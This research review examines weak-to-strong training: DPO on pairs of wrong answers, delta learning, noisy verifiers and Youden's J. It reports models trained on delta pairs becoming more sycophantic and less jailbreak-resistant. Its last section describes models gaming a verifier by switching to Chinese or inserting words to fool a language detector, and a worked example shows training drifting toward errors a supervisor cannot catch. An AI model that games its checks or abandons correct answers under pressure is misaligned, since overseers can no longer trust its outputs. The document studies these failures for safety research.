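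Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers per run. GPT-4o supplied the rankings for six runs on each task. In two others, the measure of wrongness ranked the pairs directly. For comparison, they also trained models on pairs in which a right answer beat a wrong one:

| Task | Before training | GPT-4o's rankings, six runs | The measure's rankings, two runs | Right over wrong, two runs |
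|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 17.9% to 30.3% | 18.2%, 22.6% | 15.3%, 26.8% |
| Biography | 2.7% | 4.3% to 12.9% | 10.8%, 8.6% | not tested |
| Three-blank puzzle | 55.5% | 56.5% to 62.7% | 57.6%, 58.1% | 80.5%, 78.7% |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 66.0% to 69.8% | 68.9%, 69.7% | 69.2%, 71.1% |

Training on pairs of wrong answers raised accuracy in nearly every run. On the puzzles, pairs that included a right answer worked far better, adding 23 to 25 points compared with at most 7 for pairs of wrong answers. On shortest paths, pairs with a right answer had no advantage, and mixing both kinds of pair gave the best result, 30.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest that ranking wrong answers helped more with paths and biographies because these are open-ended, while multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong options to learn from.

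The method was also fragile. When four alternatives to DPO were run on the path task with their default settings, one collapsed in all six setups, another collapsed in four, and the other two left the model worse than before training.

### How much the gains prove

The ranker was GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so these results do not show a student overtaking its supervisor. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's knowledge, passed on through its preferences.

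The experiment also needed an answer key to remove the right answers. A supervisor who cannot recognize right answers could not have built this training set, and Yao and colleagues call the scenario contrived. The filtering may also have helped the student. On a multiple-choice question, the right option never appears in a pair, so if DPO lowers the probability of both answers, the right option gains probability regardless of which answer the ranker preferred. None of the runs included a control with the same pairs in random order, which would have separated this effect from the effect of the ranking.

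The test sets were small, with about 38 questions on paths and 62 on each of the other tasks. The path scores are consistent with ten answers per question, which would mean 54 right answers out of 380 before training and 115 in the best run. The standard error of this 16-point gain would be 3 points if the ten answers to a question were independent, and about 9 if they were always right or wrong together. The headline figure is also the best of six runs. All six improved on the starting score, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but its size is uncertain.

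More accurate rankings did not consistently produce more right answers. On paths, training on the measure's own rankings, which are accurate by definition, led to fewer right answers than training on GPT-4o's rankings of the pairs with the widest gaps. Yao and colleagues found a clear correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in right answers on biographies, but no significant correlation across all tasks. Training on pairs with wide gaps may help more than training on pairs with narrow ones, or GPT-4o may have favored sound reasoning that path length does not capture. Much of the gain may also have come from something other than the order of the answers.

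Biographies are a special case because they have no single right answer. Yao and colleagues counted one as correct if Wikipedia passages supported more than 90% of its claims, so a model that keeps reducing its share of errors will eventually write a correct one. A model may also be able to pass 90% by making fewer and safer claims.

The gap between improving wrong answers and producing more right ones is widest in a test on a new task. Yao and colleagues gave the models trained on shortest paths a different problem, finding the maximum flow through a network. Before training, wrong answers scored 0.11 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, and accuracy was 6.9%. After training on GPT-4o's rankings, six models gave wrong answers that were much closer to the right value, scoring between 0.33 and 0.35, but their accuracy was only between 6.6% and 10.9%. In the two models trained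 on the measure's own rankings, wrong answers improved less, to 0.15 and 0.20, and accuracy was 4.9% and 7.4%.

Rankings did not clearly improve accuracy on two sets of questions with no obvious measure of how wrong an answer is. Two wrong diagnoses, like two wrong capital cities, may have no meaningful order. Accuracy went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5% on medical exam questions, and from 10.5% to between 6.8% and 10.8% on university science problems.

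### What would show a student passing its ranker

A convincing experiment would use a ranker that is weaker than the student and can't see the correct answers. The training pairs would come from the student's own attempts, including any that were right. Other copies of the student would train on the same pairs ranked at random, to show how much of the gain depended on the ranking. With about 1,000 test questions, a rise in accuracy from 14% to 19% would have a standard error of less than 2 points.

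The student's score after training should also be compared with what the ranker could score using the student's original answers. A ranker who cannot answer a question can still compare ten of those answers and submit the best. This score corresponds to the elimination score for a supervisor who rejects answers. If at least one of the ten is right on 40% of questions, a ranker who always puts right answers first scores 40%. A student that scores 30% after training has then learned only part of what the ranker could already do.

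Two studies from 2026 each meet some of these conditions. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a ranker much smaller than the student. A model with 125 million parameters learned from human preferences on 30% of a set of chat data, ranked the remaining pairs, and so supplied the training data for a model ten times its size. Each pair counted in proportion to the ranker's confidence:

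weight = 2σ(d) − 1

Here d is the gap between the ranker's scores for the two answers, and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The student did better than one trained on human preferences for the full data set. Like Yao and colleagues' results on paths, this suggests that pairs with a wide gap are the most useful. But the answers were not all wrong, and Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often a separate reward model scored the student's new answers higher than its old ones. Higher scores from another ranker don't show that more of the answers were true.

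*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) comes closer in how it measures success. It trains models on programming contests that have no known best solution, where an official program scores each entry, and then tests them on benchmarks with exact right answers. This can show whether learning to produce better imperfect solutions carries over to producing correct ones. The scoring program cannot write code, so any student that can will outperform it. But it never ranks two entries incorrectly on its own tests, as a weak human or model would.

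Researchers can also rank answers without judging each one, which removes the need for a strong ranker. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues paired answers from two small models and assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

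## Learning from the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one

That assumption fails on some questions, because a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues need it to hold only on average. Their delta learning hypothesis says that a student can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two answers even when neither is better than its own. The hypothesis has two conditions:

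1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student would write, so imitating it does not help and may do harm.
2. Training on the pair still improves the student, and takes it beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The individual answers may be right or wrong, as long as the supervisor knows which of the two models is better overall.

In the pilot experiment that suggested this idea, Geng and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and kept only answers from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it on the remaining preference pairs with DPO instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

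### Counting headings

To control quality exactly, Geng and colleagues defined it as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings on average before training:

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2 | none used | 2.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
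| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it used. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the order within the pair caused the change. The size of the increase is less informative, because this habit seems unusually easy to exaggerate. After training to imitate answers with nine headings, the model also overshot, using 24.6.

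### A model's own answers against a smaller model's

A second experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller 3B model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. The training data therefore contained no preferred answer better than what the 8B model could already write.

| Training of the 8B model | Average on eight benchmarks |
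|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| Preferring its own answers to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| Preferring the 3B model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small, though scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks. This result is still the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis, because the student could not have picked up new knowledge from the chosen answers.

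### Matching data ranked by GPT-4o

The largest experiment used Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. In that recipe, models with up to 72 billion parameters write the answers and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used two small models to write the answers and no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks:

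| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o's rankings | several models | 63.0 |

A supervisor who always submitted the larger Qwen model's answer would score 57.5, so the student beat both this supervisor and its own starting score by about 6 points. GPT-4o's judgements were not necessary. When GPT-4o ranked the same Qwen answers, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and the student trained on its rankings scored 62.9. The approach also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its original, judged data.

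The 3B-over-1.5B result is a less pure case of delta learning than the averages suggest. The 3B model initially outscored the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the total gain. On MATH, for example, the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but the 3B model scored 63.1. On the four benchmarks where the student started ahead, it gained 2.6 points on average, mostly on a test of following instructions.

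The weakest pairs are better evidence. The 1.5B model matched or trailed the student on every benchmark except MATH. The two models that wrote the training answers scored only 66.2 and 39.2 on school mathematics problems, yet the student's score on them rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

Much of this improvement may be elicitation. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu scored 42.6 on MATH and 83.4 on the school problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, scores 43.0 and 83.7. The base model could evidently be trained to perform at this level, and the pairs may have brought out ability it already had.

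### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues then trained the student on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' scores widened, but its results levelled off beyond a gap of about 0.55 points.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Once the model writing them was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. Training on pairs with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than imitating the 72B model's answers did. This comparison favours pairs somewhat, because the student, Tülu, had already imitated many strong answers.

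Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In both, training lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect this hurt the student because both answers were much better than its own, so training discouraged good behaviour. If so, correctly ranking two excellent answers can be less useful than correctly ranking two mediocre ones.

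### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each question is a list of d random numbers, x, and the right answer is "yes" if a weighted sum of them is positive. The true weights are θ\*, and a model is its own list of weights, θ. Its accuracy depends only on its cosine similarity with the truth, α, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

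error rate = arccos(α)/π

Two teachers answer every question. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's answer. When they agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all questions, training moves the student's weights in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher, scaled to length 1. Each teacher's weights have a part that points towards the truth and an error part at right angles to it. Subtracting them leaves α_c − α_r pointing towards the truth, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however poor both are. It also leaves the difference between their errors. For a student with weights of length 1, accuracy improves at first if

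κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0

Here α₀ is the student's similarity to the truth, and e₀, e_c and e_r are the error parts. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is large when two lists point the same way. The term before the minus sign is the useful signal, and the term after it is the harm done when the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own.

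Suppose the student and the two teachers have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 63% and 56%:

1. The useful signal is (0.4 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072.
2. The student's error part has length √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. The teachers' error parts have lengths √(1 − 0.16) = 0.917 and √(1 − 0.04) = 0.980.
3. If the teachers' errors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other, the difference between them has length √(0.84 + 0.96) = 1.342.
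4. If the student's error has a correlation of r with this difference, the harm is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.342 × r, or 0.644r.
5. The harm cancels the signal when r = 0.072/0.644, or about 0.11.

Below that correlation, two much weaker teachers improve a student that is right 80% of the time, because their mistakes mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's own. The teachers disagree on 47% of questions, and the stronger one is right on only 57% of those.

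A correlation of 0.11 is a low limit, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. With 2,000 dimensions, a typical correlation is about 0.02. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% would help a student with 80% accuracy.

### When the models share mistakes

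Because language models learn from much of the same human text rather than being drawn at random, their errors could easily have a correlation above 0.11. The theorem allows the student to share the teachers' errors, but requires that its errors not resemble the stronger teacher's much more than the weaker teacher's. If all three models repeat the same myth, the teachers give the same answer, so the pair has no effect and the student keeps the myth without becoming worse.

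In the worked example, suppose the student's error has a correlation of 0.3 with each teacher's error. The harm is 0.48 × 0.3 × (0.917 − 0.980), or about −0.01, so the correlation helps slightly. If only the correlation with the stronger teacher rises to 0.5, the harm becomes 0.079, which exceeds the useful signal of 0.072, so training makes the student worse.

It helps if the two teachers share errors, because subtraction removes them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9 instead of zero, the difference between those errors would shrink from 1.342 to 0.43, and the student could then tolerate a correlation of 0.35 with that difference. This is a reason to take both teachers from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did.

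The harmful pattern is plausible, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 130 language models gave the same wrong answers, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. A capable student might therefore share more errors with the larger teacher than with the smaller one. This evidence is indirect, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy with each other, not strong models with weak ones.

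They also tested weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain was new knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on true labels got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42% of the time. Eliciting what the student already knew cannot explain those answers if training on true labels brings out all of that knowledge.

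Choosing teachers from a different family than the student's may reduce shared errors, but probably not by much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They explain this with a formula:

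both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation would reduce joint errors to 4.2%.

The theorem concerns directions in a model's weights and the difference between two teachers, so it can't be applied directly to these correlations. A more direct test would take questions on which the teachers disagree and count how often the student makes the stronger teacher's mistake instead of the weaker one's. Tülu, a Llama-based student, gained more from Qwen pairs than from Llama pairs, which is consistent with a family effect. But the larger Qwen model was also far better at mathematics than the larger Llama model, which could explain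 the difference instead.

### Adoption in later models

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, made delta learning part of their standard training. For the reasoning version, they paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these averages over ten benchmarks for a 7B student:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
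| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Student before this stage | 70.3 |
| Student after imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Student after training on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training on the pairs helped the student where imitation hurt it, as Geng and colleagues would predict. But the student finished 10 points below the model that wrote the chosen answers, so it did not surpass its supervisor. It solved more competition problems within 32 attempts than it had before, which suggests that training did more than increase how often it gave right answers it could already produce. Reinforcement learning then brought the student to 74.1, compared with 71.9 when the developers skipped the pairs, although each figure comes from a single run.

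For the version without long reasoning, the developers compared delta learning with rankings by GPT-4.1. A student that started at 51.9 reached 57.6 with delta pairs, 57.4 with GPT-4.1's rankings and 60.4 with both. GPT-4.1 ranked answers from a pool of models. At first, the developers replaced older models in the pool with better ones, but this did not help, apparently because the chosen and rejected answers had become too similar. Results improved when they added weak models to the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

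The method does not always work on another model without changes. When Instella-MoE's developers reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, their model at first became less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks and has mechanisms that spread the work evenly among them. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), training succeeded after the developers switched those mechanisms off during DPO.

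A wider comparison was less favourable. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a set of prompts with answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, and replaced those answers with new ones from a single pair of models at a time. The judge-ranked data improved all six of their main students on average. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of the six worse, and the other three were either unchanged or far below their scores with the judge-ranked data. For a seventh student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judge-ranked data raised the score by 4.8 points, while single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average.

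### Everything that differs between the two models

Curci and colleagues argue that the student learns to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. Suppose some feature of style appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

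If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a classifier that sees only whether an answer has bullet points, and guesses when both or neither do, will pick the larger model's answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower this rate. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

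Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, should weaken such shortcuts, because no single style then always wins. Using nine models improved the average for three of four students, but they remained well below the level they reached with judged data.

Answer length may explain part of the disagreement with Geng and colleagues. In their best pairs, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6B model. Length cannot explain all of the disagreement, because pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias and still gave poor results.

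Some differences between the two models are harmful. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

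The delta pairs caused most of this increase. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and training on their pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the pairs reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates strongly predicted the student's rate.

Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the data set, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase in this behaviour, so most of it came from the contrast between the two models. A supervisor could approve every ranking in such a data set and still train the student to give up correct answers.

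Geng and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their safety tests. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, 49% of the time, compared with 78% for the 1.5B model. After Tülu was trained on their pairs, its resistance fell from 88% to 62%. But the direction of the difference can't fully explain the drop, because training on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B also lowered Tülu's score, to 73%, even though the 3B model resisted more often than the 1B. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all these data sets partly caused the drops.

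### A direction with no stopping point

In the heading test, no pair contained more than three headings, and nothing in the data indicated that 81 was too many. DPO takes smaller steps once the student ranks a pair correctly, but it has no target where it stops.

The logistic-regression model shows how soon this can matter. Training adds a growing multiple of v to the student's weights. In the worked example, if the student's error is unrelated to the teachers' errors, its accuracy changes as follows:

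| Multiple of v added | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% |
| 0.05 | 79.6% |
| 0.10 | 79.5% |
| 0.50 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% |
| No limit | 54.7% |

The best possible gain is about a tenth of a percentage point, and training twice as long as the optimum erases it. With unlimited training, the student's own knowledge no longer matters, and the student ends up less accurate than either teacher. Accordingly, Geng and colleagues' theorem guarantees improvement only for a suitable length of training, which they call a "sweet spot". If the teachers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best gain would be about 0.9 points.

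*Olmo 3* reports a similar limit in practice. Scores on a chat benchmark and on logic puzzles rose until the student had trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 delta pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on competition mathematics kept rising past the point where the others began to drop, so no single amount of training was best for everything. Curci and colleagues trained on 128,000 pairs in each run, and their single-pair students might have done better with fewer.

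Stopping early may not prevent the side effects. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 delta pairs were enough to make the student as sycophantic as the finished Olmo 3 model, roughly the same number at which the chat and puzzle scores peaked.

*Olmo 3*'s developers chose the amount of training by testing different amounts on a set of benchmarks, many of which have answer keys. A supervisor who can only rank answers has no answer key, but could compare the student's new answers with its old ones and stop training when the new ones no longer seem better. However, a supervisor who always prefers more headings would keep training for as long as the student kept adding them.

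## When the supervisor's rejections are mistaken

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a supervisor's mistake random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the answer's format or a particular word. Collecting more judgements averages out random mistakes, such as occasionally misreading an answer, but only repeats systematic ones, such as favouring answers with headings. A student can also learn to trigger systematic mistakes, because it controls what it writes, but it cannot learn to trigger random ones.

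### Mistaken exclusions on multiple-choice questions

Suppose a supervisor names one of K options as wrong, and with probability e mistakenly names the right one. Otherwise it picks evenly among the wrong options. The student can find the right answer as long as the labels exclude it less often than any other option:

1. The labels exclude the right option with probability e.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − e, covers K − 1 wrong options, so the labels exclude each of them with probability (1 − e)/(K − 1).
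3. The right option stands out if e < (1 − e)/(K − 1). Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in e gives e < 1/K.

The limit is 25% for four options and 0.1% for 1,000. Someone picking at random would hit the right option at the same rate, so the supervisor only has to do better than chance. With many options, though, chance is already a very low error rate.

Mistakes do harm well before they reach the limit. The gap between the two exclusion rates shrinks to 1 − K·e of its error-free size, and halving the gap means the student needs at least four times as many labels to see it:

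| Options | Highest tolerable rate of mistakes | Gap left with 1% mistakes | Gap left with 4% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 96% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | none | none |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | none | none |

A student that knows e can correct for the mistakes. With q(k) again standing for the share of labels that exclude option k, the recovery formula becomes:

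p(k) = (1 − e − (K − 1)·q(k)) / (1 − K·e)

When a question has four options and one definite answer, a supervisor with a 10% error rate rejects the right option 10% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time. The original formula would give the right answer a probability of 70%, and the corrected one gives 100%. The best guess is the same either way, so random mistakes mainly mean that the student needs more labels and is less confident.

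The 1/K limit depends on the supervisor spreading its correct exclusions evenly across the wrong answers. Suppose A is right, and the labels exclude A 5% of the time, B 2%, and C and D 46.5% each. The 5% error rate is far below the 25% limit for four options, but a student that picks the least excluded option will choose B, and more labels will make it more certain. If the supervisor had a blind spot and treated A and B alike, the student would have an even chance of choosing A. Here, it could avoid the error only if it already had a transition matrix giving the probability that the supervisor excludes each option, given the right answer.

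A supervisor with a low average error rate can also have a high error rate on some questions. Suppose it wrongly excludes the right answer on 2% of ordinary questions but on 60% of counterintuitive ones. If one question in ten is counterintuitive, its overall error rate is 7.8%. A student that can tell the two kinds apart will still learn wrong answers to the counterintuitive questions, so it can score at most 90%.

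### Youden's J

Open-ended questions have no K, so they require another measure of how much verifier error reinforcement learning can tolerate. Rad and colleagues use Youden's J, the share of right answers that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that passes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

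Under GRPO, if the student is right with probability a, a right answer's expected reward is J·(1 − a) above the group's average, and a wrong answer's is J·a below it. When J is positive, training therefore favours right answers even if the verifier makes many mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' model, the student's accuracy changes at the rate

η · (J/s) · [a(1 − a)]²

where η is again the step size and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect verifier, this reduces to the formula given earlier. The sign of J alone determines the direction. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, drifts without a trend if J is zero, and falls towards zero if J is negative. Noise changes how long this takes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". As a rough guide, a J of 0.5 doubles the number of training steps.

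They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. The training set had 10,239 problems, and the researchers randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at fixed rates. Each score is an average of five runs on 594 other problems:

| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
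| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model started at 12.8%, so the results change direction where the theory predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse, because the training program also gave no reward to answers that exceeded it, which lowers J further if the model starts to ramble.

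Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, so the experiment does not show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The theory predicts the same final accuracy only without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With that penalty, accuracy settles between its starting value and 100%, and a lower J leaves it closer to the starting value.

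The formula explains why the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 had different effects. At the starting accuracy, the verifier that rejected 70% of right programs passed only 4% of all programs, so the rewards varied little and s was 0.19. The verifier that passed 70% of wrong programs passed 74% of all programs, and s was 0.44. GRPO divides by s, so the model should have learned about 2.3 times as fast from the first verifier at the start. Much later in training, the second verifier has the advantage, because the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects right answers, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

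### How noise tests can flatter a verifier

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a model on programming problems with corrupted test results. Their model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.487 before training, where 1 means that every program passes every test. In the main experiment, each group of 16 answers had some chance of having all its test results reversed at once:

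| Chance that a group's results are reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.599 |

A second sweep varied the rates of the two kinds of mistake separately, from 5% to 50% each. The best scores in its 25 runs ranged from 0.906, with few mistakes, to 0.781, when both rates were 50%.

That last figure looks better than the theory allows, since J is zero when both rates are 50%. But the corruption didn't affect the reward's penalty for answers without a block of code, so the model could still learn to finish its answers properly, which raises the score. The researchers also took the best score from each run. The sweep had only one run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

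Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of noise. It either leaves the comparison between the 16 answers intact or exactly reverses it, so if one group in ten is reversed, the other nine easily outweigh it. Noise on individual answers scrambles the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, which reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed, a rate at which J is still 0.4.

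Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not represent persistent blind spots. They came closer to representing them by replacing the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the student's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the student's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers passed over 90% of the right programs they saw, so the smaller one's problem was the wrong programs it also passed.

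### Why an average J misleads

J treats all wrong answers alike, but a real supervisor catches some errors far more often than others. Suppose a supervisor passes right answers 80% of the time, clumsy errors 10% of the time and one persuasive error 90% of the time. At first, 40% of the student's answers are right, 57% are clumsy errors and 3% are the persuasive error. The supervisor passes 14% of the wrong answers overall, so J is 0.80 − 0.14, or 0.66. This should be a good supervisor by Rad and colleagues' rule.

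Now let the student learn in rounds. In each round the supervisor judges the student's answers, and the student then gives each kind of answer in proportion to how many of them passed:

| Round | Right | Clumsy errors | Persuasive error | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 79% | 14% | 7% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% | −0.08 |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% | −0.10 |
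| 22 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 11% | 0% | 89% | −0.10 |

The supervisor behaves the same way in every round. J falls because training removes the errors the supervisor can catch and leaves the one it can't. After round 3, the persuasive error passes more often than the average answer and the right answer passes less often than average, so accuracy declines. GRPO takes steps of different sizes, so the timing would differ, but once only two kinds of answer are left, it also favours the one that passes more often.

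Rad and colleagues' rule still holds at each moment of training, and they note that a verifier's error rates may drift as the student changes. But J measured before training predicts only the first steps. For right answers to prevail in the long run, the supervisor must pass them more often than *every* wrong answer the student can produce. Similarly, a student trained on multiple-choice questions needs labels that exclude the right option less often than every other option.

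This limits what the student can learn from the supervisor. The student can exceed the supervisor's unaided score, and in this example its accuracy more than doubles in two rounds. But where the supervisor prefers an error to the correct answer, further training moves the student towards the error. Stopping at round 3 would avoid most of the damage, but the supervisor can't tell when to stop, because the share of answers it accepts keeps rising, from 40% at the start to 81% in round 3 and 89% in round 40.

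Measurements on real verifiers show a similar decline. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without access to reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. If both of the worse rates applied to a strong student working on hard problems, J would be 0.51 − 0.83, or −0.32. The true figure could be higher, because the two rates come from different breakdowns of the data. Still, a supervisor is evidently least reliable on the hard problems where a strong student would have the most to gain.

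### Whether training finds the persuasive error

Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a perfect verifier. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, learned to add and subtract long decimal numbers. They started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier. Random errors slowed their learning but hardly affected their final accuracy.

Systematically rejecting right answers also did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

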